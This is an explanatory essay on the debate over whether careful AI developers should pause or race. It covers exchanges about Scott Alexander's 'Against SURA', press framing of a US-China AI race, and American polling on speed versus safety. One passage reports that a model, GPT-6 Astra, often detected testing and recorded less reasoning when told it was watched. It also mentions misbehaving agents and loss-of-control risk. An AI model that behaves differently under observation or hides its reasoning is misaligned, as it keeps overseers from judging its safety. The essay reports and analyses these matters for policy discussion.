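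Irving's company would face ambiguous evidence too, because it would have to judge whether others were responding before it started training again. But it would be stopped while the evidence was unclear, whereas a company that had made only a conditional promise would be racing. A bigger problem is that rivals may wait out the pause. If they know the company will resume after three months without a response, they can keep training and gain three months on it. The company would also be using up its lead early, when under Plan C it should keep as much as possible for the end. A limited pause would set the company back much less than the kind Alexander describes, but a pause that is easier to end also puts less pressure on others.

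### Who has to justify what

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, objects to where Alexander puts the burden of proof, which matters a good deal here because the evidence is poor. Alexander wants people who call for stopping to show that it would help, while Mowshowitz wants the people building AI to show that building it helps. He writes that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing is to stop and tell everyone else to stop, and you need "a damn good reason" to carry on.

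Mowshowitz concedes more than his title suggests. He agrees that a global pause would be best, that it probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that SURA would hurt Plan C if every careful developer followed it in full. But in practice the choice is usually whether one more researcher should quit or one more critic should speak up. He isn't sure whether such small steps help or hurt, but he expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C. He thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but not every person or group has to. One organisation can campaign for a treaty while another studies alignment.

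Mowshowitz also thinks that some acts may be wrong whatever their expected results. He is not a deontologist (someone who judges acts mainly by moral rules), but he thinks that building something that might kill everyone breaks about as serious a rule as there is. Someone who agrees with him will give little weight to the arithmetic above, just as most people wouldn't poison a reservoir because somebody else was planning to use a stronger poison. Alexander could answer that if the careful company stays out, everyone still drinks the stronger poison. For anyone who judges by results, that could be a very good reason to take part, provided the others would go ahead anyway and the careful company's version really is less dangerous.

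In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who has surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts for years, thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation, and that a world that stopped would very probably start again one day. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to a person on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. This is a strong argument for Plan A. It supports SURA less, because Alexander worries that only the careful part of the world will stop, rather than that the whole world will stop for too long.

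### Good guys on every side

Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacked the premise that anyone can identify the careful side reliably enough to base a plan on it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on November 28. He compares "Against SURA" with a tweet by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering and jingoistic. He says Alexander's tone is much wiser, but the two plans are functionally almost the same. He summarizes both as the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should hurry to build it and do what is necessary before the bad guys become truly dangerous.

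Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. In one of them, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people. Racing to build AI is also symmetric. A careless company that believes it is careful can sincerely follow Plan C, and so can a Chinese laboratory that thinks its own country should lead. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. When every developer who feels careful tries to get further ahead, they create the race that all of them say they dislike.

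Buterin also considers the possibility that fears of superintelligence are wrong and AI changes the world only as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the nineteenth century, countries outside Europe faced industrialised opponents without industry of their own, and he doubts that they would want a small group in one country to decide who gets the benefits of AI. He says he has only medium confidence in these views, and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy".

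Every side can make this argument, and several already have. OpenAI's founders made it about Google, and Anthropic's made a version of it about OpenAI. But the same claim can be justified when one developer makes it and unjustified when another does. That is a reason to ask for better evidence than a developer's word, but not to reject every such claim. Outsiders could in principle check one part of Plan C, because it requires the careful company to stop near the end, which the jingoist never offers to do. Buterin's objection is strongest if nobody can check this, or if the company decides for itself when the end has come.

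### Ukraine, cartels and doomsday devices

Alexander answered Buterin on X, the site that used to be Twitter. His first choice, he repeated, was for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, and his second was for the most careful companies to agree on one among themselves. He accepted that they might fail to. What he rejected was the idea that, once bargaining has failed, people should press whichever side they think is better to surrender. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the four analogies he gave:

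- Both American parties lie and include many bad people, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and doesn't want their candidates to drop out.
- War is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, its soldiers to desert or arms makers to stop supplying it.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but not one country alone while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter, but if honest people left it, bad people would dominate public debate.

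Ben Pace offered four of his own on December 3:

- Drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. The government breaks up the cartels' plot. Should it reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too?
- One country is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and seize power. A third country races to do so first, in order to disarm it. You lead the strongest nuclear power and have foiled the first country's plan. Should you reward the third?
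- An addictive social network is killing its users. A rival network is just as deadly, but its builders mean to make it safe, or get people off social media, once everyone has joined. Should you join it?
- Your company works on AI safety and its competitor is building a doomsday device. Your company decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Should you stay?

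Two features matter most for the AI case. The careless developers are still working, and the careful developer's own project could kill everyone. The analogies compare like this:

| Analogy | Who is choosing | Is the worse side still active? | Could the better side's project kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for the lesser evil | A voter, donor or candidate | Yes | No |
| Ukraine's defence | A country, soldier or arms maker | Yes | No |
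| Nuclear disarmament | A nuclear power | Yes | Yes, if it used its weapons |
| Staying on Twitter | An honest user | Yes | No |
| Rival militias | A government | No | No |
| A third nuclear power | The strongest nuclear power | No | Yes |
| Deadly social networks | A possible member | Yes | Yes |
| Two doomsday devices | An employee | Yes | Yes |

All of Alexander's analogies preserve the point he cares about, that the worse side goes on when the better side gives up, but most leave out the danger from the better side itself. Ukraine is the least like an AI company, because Russia invaded it and Ukraine's army doesn't endanger all of humanity, whereas Anthropic's founders chose to start a company that builds frontier AI. Nuclear weapons are a better match, but they can deter an enemy without anyone firing them, while Plan C ends with a company releasing a superintelligence. The voting analogy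 understates his case in one respect, because a careful developer that loses a winner-take-all race can't try again in a few years as a losing political party can.

The stories about the militias and the third nuclear power miss Alexander's point completely. In both, someone strong enough to stop everybody has already dealt with the worse side. Alexander would want that authority to stop the others as well, which is Plan A. To test Plan C, you would have to imagine that the government can't stop the cartels. Many people would then reconsider the militia, and their answer would depend on whether they trusted it to hand back power. But the stories do show that other people have to live with the results of a project they never agreed to, which Alexander's analogies mostly leave out.

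The analogies to social networks and doomsday devices share both features of the AI case, so they are harder for Alexander to dismiss. But they leave out the possibility that the better side succeeds. A doomsday device has no good version, whereas a careful AI developer claims to have a real chance of building something that benefits everyone. People who accept Pace's comparison must already believe that this chance is very small, and those who accept the Ukraine comparison must already believe that the careful side's weapons are safe in its own hands. People who disagree about alignment will therefore find different analogies obvious.

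### The factual questions underneath

Much of the dispute would disappear if people knew how hard alignment is. If solving it takes decades, a lead of a few months is almost worthless and the careful company should stop. If very advanced AIs can do most of the work in a few months, it matters enormously which company leads during that time. Mowshowitz finds the arguments that alignment is hopeless under Plan C good but not fully convincing. He thinks alignment could turn out to be difficult but "super doable", and that superintelligence could go badly even if researchers solve alignment. The best evidence about the difficulty would come from systems that don't exist yet, so it is hard to get without taking the risk of building them.

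The formal models show that the value of a lead also depends on its length and on what the other developers do. The leads in Alexander's examples are only two and six months long, and the first is a joint lead. Two companies that share a lead have to trust each other not to use the pause to pull ahead.

The evidence is mixed on whether a company would use its lead for safety. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*. That is a real sacrifice, though a company that delays a release can still use the model for its own research. Mowshowitz adds that circumstances sometimes leave Anthropic little choice in ways that aren't obvious, so it can be hard to tell which sacrifices were voluntary.

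The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November is harder to assess. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks in its October share prospectus. The author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because false statements in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, but notes that the company alone decides when it is ready to begin training.

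Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It exempted safety work, and it decides for itself what qualifies. Plan C would have the same problem on a larger scale. A company using up its lead on safety would have its most advanced AIs do alignment research, and some of the findings would probably also make the next model more capable.

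OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is the most discouraging case. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, credits OpenAI with pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks, which was expensive. But safety testers then found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company following Plan C would face a similar choice at the end, with a more dangerous system and a rival about to catch up. The case shows that a company can pause sincerely and still release a model before anyone knows whether it is safe, though it doesn't prove that a more careful company would do the same.

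It is also unclear whether resignations and pauses move governments. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* attributes the change of mood in September partly to misbehaving AI agents and partly to resignations, including that of an Anthropic engineer who put the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade above 10%. The resignations came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, so it is difficult to say how much either would have achieved alone. However, Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, more than three years after over 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed a letter asking for a six-month pause. The pauses that companies made in 2026 were narrower than the one Irving proposes, so they are a poor test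 of it.

### A small circle

The people in this dispute know each other's work well. Since he was a teenager, Buterin has counted Alexander among his top five heroes. Pace worried that Alexander might lose because so many people were writing against him, and said that the strongest argument should win, not the loudest. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander believes there is a consensus for SURA among effective altruists and the rationalists who gather on LessWrong. Mowshowitz says they don't agree even on working only for Plan A. LessWrong users gave Alexander's post 515 points and Irving's 438. These scores don't suggest a consensus either way, although people often vote for a post because it is interesting.

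These writers have thought about AI for years, and nearly all of them take human extinction seriously as a possibility, so neither their agreements nor their disagreements are evidence of public opinion. They also disagree about what would happen if more people got involved. Grace says that some of those around her think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that might do anything if woken, but she doesn't think that getting the public involved is very dangerous.

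## How news and commentary describe the race

People are much more likely to come across the race in the news, usually as a contest between the United States and China, than in the LessWrong argument over SURA. Several research groups have studied how the press describes AI, but only some counted references to a race.

### Counting the race

The main early work is *Mainframes* (2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. The researchers looked for passages that described AI development as a race between two or more parties, which could be governments or companies. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry" all counted.

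The researchers also recorded why each article brought up the race. Most used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share called for change or criticised the idea of a race. In the United States, the people most often associated with using the race to urge change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The number of articles that mentioned a race rose over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

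A much larger study followed. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources in the United States between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted an article as race framing if a term such as "arms race", "rivalry", "battle" or "strategic advantage" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. They used similar lists of terms for three other descriptions:

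| How the article describes AI | Times found, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A race or contest | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| A cause of mass unemployment | 688 | 0.5% |
| An economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

The race was the most common of the four stories, but only 2.6% of AI articles contained any of them. Many of the other articles just reported what companies were doing.

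The count of 1,702 could be too low, because the study's listed search terms include "arms race" but not "race" alone. The search may therefore have missed an article quoting a senator who said that America must win the AI race. The count could also be too high, because about 30% of the race articles came from three press release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire). A release promising customers a strategic advantage from AI could have matched the search without mentioning a rival country. The total also combines contests between companies with contests between countries. The articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation and Donald Trump more than any other person.

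Imbrie and colleagues suggest that specialist foreign-policy publications took up the race first and that general newspapers then converged on it. The dates are consistent with this, but the study doesn't trace who copied whom. Politicians could have influenced both.

### Newer studies of AI coverage

More recent content analyses cover tone and speakers better than they cover the race. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), examined Swiss, German, British and American news from November 2020 to November 2022, partly by hand and partly by computer. They had no separate category for a race among their six, and put rivalry between countries under economic consequences, where they counted pride in a national AI industry as optimism and dependence on China as pessimism. Articles mostly discussed progress and economic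 consequences, usually favourably, and said little about ethics. Businesspeople and scientists were prominent among the speakers.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 comparison articles, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models each summarized the moral of every article in a sentence and a few keywords. North American morals more often concerned risk, greed and bias, and less often concerned progress, cooperation or competitiveness. The lower frequency of competitiveness is a little surprising if the race dominated American coverage, but the researchers did not code for a race, and a moral about beating China could have appeared under another word.

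The caution in North American coverage of AI may mostly reflect how the region's newspapers write about everything. About 33% of North American AI articles were negative in tone, compared with 13–15% in the other regions, but North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at about 41%. North American AI articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, and this gap fell to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone.

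A 2024 analysis of Chinese state-aligned media found consistent optimism about AI, national pride, and almost no mention of risk, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes. *Digital technology races between China and the US* (Xie and Jiang, 2025) found growing "techno-nationalism" in American coverage of Chinese technology, based on 2,106 reports from The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal between 2016 and 2023. The sample covers digital technology as a whole, from 5G to online shopping, so it can't show how often the newspapers wrote about an AI race.

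The idea that AI is coming regardless, which is part of the careful-first argument, appears in the press as well as in company documents. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023, in which a sense of "open-ended technological inevitability" kept recurring. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words of talk about AI by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers very consistently described AI as a journey with a race in it, while campaigners and academics used many different descriptions.

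None of these studies records whether articles present developers as responsible or reckless, and no other study seems to. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three American daily newspapers, comes closest. It finds that articles are more positive when only developers or vendors discuss their own AI tools. But an article can be positive about a product without describing its maker as cautious. To measure how the press portrays developers, researchers would have to record which developers each article names, whether it calls them careful or careless, and who makes that judgement. Without such a study, nobody knows how often the press treats Anthropic as the careful company or China as the reckless country.

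### How China became the reckless rival

Well before he discussed SURA, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that people who feared unaligned AI had specific reasons for calling its development a race. These included the careful-first argument about companies and, for some, the expectation that AI would set off a sudden burst of progress. He thinks others repeated the phrase without asking what it assumed. He contrasts AI with cars, since nobody bases American car policy on winning a "car race" against China.

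American officials had their own worries, which Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. This was an ordinary argument about competitiveness that didn't depend on China being careless.

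After ChatGPT came out, some officials in the Biden administration became convinced that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate for a long time. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. These beliefs made the contest between countries look much like the one between companies, in which the right side had to win for everyone's sake. China, already the rival, was seen as the wrong side.

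People who cast China as the reckless developer make two different accusations. One is that its government would use a working AI to oppress or conquer people, and the other is that its developers would take fewer precautions and lose control of the AI. Amodei made both accusations in one sentence in September 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke observe in The Wire China that American companies use the prospect of "unsafe Chinese AGI" to argue against regulation at home.

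The accusation that China's government would misuse AI needs different evidence from the accusation that Chinese developers are careless, though it is easy to move from one to the other. China's censorship and surveillance are good evidence about how its government might use AI, but very weak evidence about whether engineers in Hangzhou test their models properly.

Bauschard thinks it is inconsistent for Amodei to fear that autonomous systems will escape human control and yet assume that China's will obey the Chinese state. This is slightly unfair, because Amodei names loss of control as the first danger and military domination as what would follow if China avoided it. Bauschard's other complaint is harder to answer. Amodei doesn't explain what China would have to lead in, by how much or for how long before it could dominate anyone militarily. Even a country whose AI scores better on tests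 needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers to build drones. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could tempt China to act against Taiwan or American AI projects if it thought it would soon lose the chance.

The evidence on Chinese carelessness is mixed, and it has changed recently. In a December 1 Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. But Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes independent tests for severe risks, which no other major Chinese company had done. DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, and Alibaba kept its most powerful one closed. In September a Chinese government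 policy document on AI safety added loss of control to its list of risks.

Thorbecke argues that work like this weakens the "but-China" argument against slowing down in the United States. It does weaken the claim that Chinese developers don't care, but it doesn't show that they are as careful as American ones, since the few good reports are recent and follow years of publishing almost nothing. Thorbecke also gives a more cynical reason to expect some caution, which is that the Communist Party is obsessed with control and has little reason to leave machines unchecked if they might threaten the Party's control.

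The contest between AI companies and the contest between the United States and China now help to excuse each other. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) calls both "barely controlled". The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports Ferguson's argument that the United States leaves its companies unregulated largely because of the contest with China, so an agreement with China has to come before regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) instead treats the race as a political tool for resisting regulation. Either way, people worried about careless American companies hear that nobody can restrain those companies because of the contest with China.

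### Is China trying to build AGI first?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has long disputed that the US and China are in a race for global dominance. In a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls this race "a fiction" in significant respects. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and racing each other.

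He and his co-authors offer several kinds of evidence in The Wire China and Transformer:

- China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy.
- The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.
- The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need.
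- Chinese companies spend far less. Zhipu, a leading developer, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its share listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.
- Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

These articles come from one group of collaborators, so their agreement adds little support. But the evidence is fairly specific, and some of it would be hard to fake. A government can leave a secret project out of a public plan more easily than it can hide an enormous concentration of chips.

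ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic quotes a Chinese vice premier who said China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". The believer replies that this is diplomacy, meant to avoid frightening the Americans further, and that the company designing China's AI chips had a prime position at a meeting with Xi Jinping. Public statements can't settle the argument, because China could make them whether or not it was racing.

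Chinese companies may be racing even if their government isn't. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI. NDTV cites a count by Nikkei in which ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, while the large American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12. Counts like this mix major models with minor variants, but the Chinese companies are clearly in a hurry, whether or not their goal is AGI.

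The careful-first argument requires only that some developer in China would build dangerous AI if the Americans stopped. A company copying American methods could do that without a Chinese Manhattan Project or any order from Beijing. The Chinese government's aims matter more for a treaty, because a government that mainly wants useful AI in factories and hospitals would give up less by agreeing to limits on AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence therefore supports a coordinated pause more than a unilateral one.

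*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the story of a race is widely believed.

### Is "race" the right word?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to treat race rhetoric as a possible danger in its own right. They considered the risks of the story alongside those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict between countries. They didn't claim the story was baseless, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

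That rivalry has since become much more serious. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and both countries want AI for their armed forces. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because it is a general-purpose technology, but agree that an AI race could include an arms race in military applications. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races instead of a single one between the United States and China. Even Bauschard accepts that if China develops better drones, the United States will need better drones and defences too.

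Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), make the most thorough case against the word "race" in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The space race ended when somebody reached the Moon, but they see no such endpoint in AI. Military powers keep developing new weapons and copying each other's. The only way to win for good would be to conquer the rival or permanently disable it, and they think anyone who intends this should say so openly.

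They also argue that developing AI faster may help the rival. OpenAI overtook Google with the transformer, which Google had published. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends more computing power reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

Arbel and Tokson discuss the best counterexamples, which are the decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines. They reply that those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers and through staff who change jobs. But AI also needs huge numbers of chips, so it resembles those cases more than their reply suggests.

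They also doubt that recursive self-improvement would give anyone a lasting lead, because returns to research usually diminish, energy and hardware would limit everyone, and a follower would catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. Their argument is plausible but far from certain, and most of the disagreement about the word "race" depends on it. Calling a long competition a "race" is misleading unless a lead compounds, which would give AI something like a finish line.

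Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, takes roughly the middle position. He considers the competition and its risks real, but thinks a strategy that assumes the race ends at AGI could produce outcomes far worse than the threat it is meant to counter.

Other critics ask who benefits from the word "race". An opinion piece in Mint from October 2026 notes that an AI company raising money has an interest in persuading investors that the race is winner-take-all. The publication Transformer gives examples. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official concluded that it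 was a sales pitch.

A claim can help someone's business and still be true, so these examples are a reason to check it rather than dismiss it. It is more telling that companies agree there is a race but use it to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that America wins, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

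Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, published in the autumn of 2026, adds that the story draws on an old American hostility toward China. It quotes the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a huge data centre in Utah despite local opposition and says that people who want China to take over should "just stop building data centers". The article cites the violence against Asian Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic and warns that more talk of a Chinese threat could lead to the same. That risk is a good reason to use such language carefully. But the article goes too far when it calls the threat mere manipulation, because the military rivalry would exist regardless of O'Leary's plans.

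### Who read the articles and who believed them

A count of articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a press release that few people read. It also leaves out what people hear from podcasts, television and friends. Race framing in 1.3% of AI articles could reach very few people or nearly everyone, depending on which articles they were.

Counting phrases can also make criticism look like support. Arbel and Tokson use the word "race" dozens of times to argue for abandoning it, yet a search for phrases like "arms race" would add their article to the total. The first CSET study recorded whether a writer was criticising the idea, but the larger one, which relied on keywords, reports no such distinction.

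CSET describes rhetoric about AI as a barometer of public and elite opinion. Rhetoric may be a reasonable measure of elite opinion, because the elite write many of the articles and supply most of the quotations. It may be a weaker measure of public opinion, because ordinary readers may skip an article, forget it or disagree with it. If journalists and readers both talk about a race, the readers may have got the idea from the journalists, or both may have got it from the president.

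Researchers can learn more by studying the coverage and then testing similar messages on people. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) did this with a representative sample of Americans. The messages they tested were about racial bias, jobs and the social effects of language models, not a race to develop AI.

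## What opinion polls show about racing and caution

After years of hearing about a race with China, most Americans think it matters whether the United States leads the world in AI, but fewer than half think it matters a great deal. Large majorities also say they would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. Because these are answers to different questions, they don't necessarily conflict, though campaigners can quote whichever they like.

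### How much Americans want to lead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026. Pollsters asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% said extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 or over giving one of those two answers, compared with 26% of people under 30.

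Of the same people, 36% thought China was ahead and 12% thought the United States was, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Republicans were less pessimistic than Democrats, but more of them still named China (30%) than the United States (17%). Amodei would let democracies use up their lead by slowing down, but only about one American in eight thinks the United States has a lead. The public may well be wrong. Still, a voter who thinks China is ahead could conclude either that America must hurry or that it has no lead to lose by regulating.

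People sounded more eager for the US to lead in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). RAND, a research institute, surveyed a representative panel of 2,000 Americans that spring. Asked to rate American leadership in developing and using AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 37% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6. Asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6. Men and older people rated American leadership higher, and people with no more than a high school diploma rated it lower. RAND's analysis doesn't compare responses by political party.

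RAND concludes that the public seems to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. The survey doesn't support this, because the question mentioned no other priorities. The same people might have rated cancer research and cheaper housing just as highly.

RAND also examined whether these answers reflected rivalry with China or the promise of the technology. It compared people by their familiarity with applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars, adjusting for sex, education and age. People who were more familiar with these applications cared more about American leadership, but were not noticeably more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to lead mostly so that it can seize the opportunities of AI, and that their worry about China reflects a broader view of China as a competitor.

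This is a reasonable guess, but familiarity is a poor measure of how promising people find the technology. Someone who follows AI closely has probably also read more about the race, and may care about leadership for that reason. Pollsters could test the guess better by asking people what they think of China and what they hope for from AI, then checking which answer better predicts how much they care about leading.

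### Support for regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about regulation without mentioning a race. In its latest survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted between June 16 and July 19, 2026, the center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent said too little, including 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans. Only 8% said too much.

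The figure had been 65% in February and March, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) breaks down the earlier answers by what people expected from AI. Among those who expected it to have a very negative impact on the country, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

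Support for policies also changed without a similar change in general pessimism about AI. Between the two surveys, which were about four months apart and mostly reached the same people, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country hardly changed (42% and then 39%). People may have been thinking about electricity bills or noise, so the increased opposition is weak evidence that fear of AI rose.

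In the spring, Annenberg also asked what kind of impact AI would have over ten years on "U.S. competition with China". Forty-three percent said negative, 5% said positive and 30% weren't sure. The result is hard to interpret because some people may have meant that America would fall behind, and others that the rivalry would become more bitter or dangerous. The first group might want to speed up AI development, and the second might want to negotiate. In its press release, Annenberg called the subject "U.S.-China relations", which fits the second meaning better.

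### When leading and caution compete

People can want their country to lead in AI and still want safety rules that slow development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The rules had the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents.

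If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% of people held both views, because 79% and 80% add up to 159%. The views are consistent, since the first question is whether a lead is worth having and the second is whether to accept fewer safeguards to get it. They would conflict only if people thought that the lead mattered more than safety, or that any delay would lose it.

Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology and so had no obvious reason to want a cautious answer. But the question was about "maintaining" rules, which may have sounded like keeping things as they were, and it didn't specify which rules.

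The AI Policy Institute got a similar answer a year earlier, though it does have an interest in a cautious one. TIME describes it as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. In its poll of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI".

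The poll's wording favored the careful approach, which included stopping the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The only benefit given for the fast approach was that America would be first. A person who worried mainly about China could have chosen caution for that reason.

In another question from the same poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage in the race to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and aggressive testing. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible, outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The more popular option is cautious, but it also relies on an American lead. It resembles the careful-first argument applied to countries, except that the careful country uses its lead to stop every country, including itself, from building the system.

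*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, conducted from April 3 to 7, 2026. Asked explicitly about the tradeoff, a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead, and more Republicans wanted regulation on those terms than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority had supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. The 2026 survey is better evidence than the other polls that voters would tolerate restraint by one country alone, although respondents had to accept only a possible loss of the lead.

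Support for a policy also depends on the alternative the pollster offers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% preferred the ban. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed in the same way. Campaigners for and against a ban could therefore both cite accurate figures from this poll.

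Three polls suggest that few Americans want AI to develop faster, but the share who want it to slow down varies. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two results from 2023. In the institute's own Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), 49% of people said AI was developing too fast and 30% said the pace was fine. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 72% preferred to slow it down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

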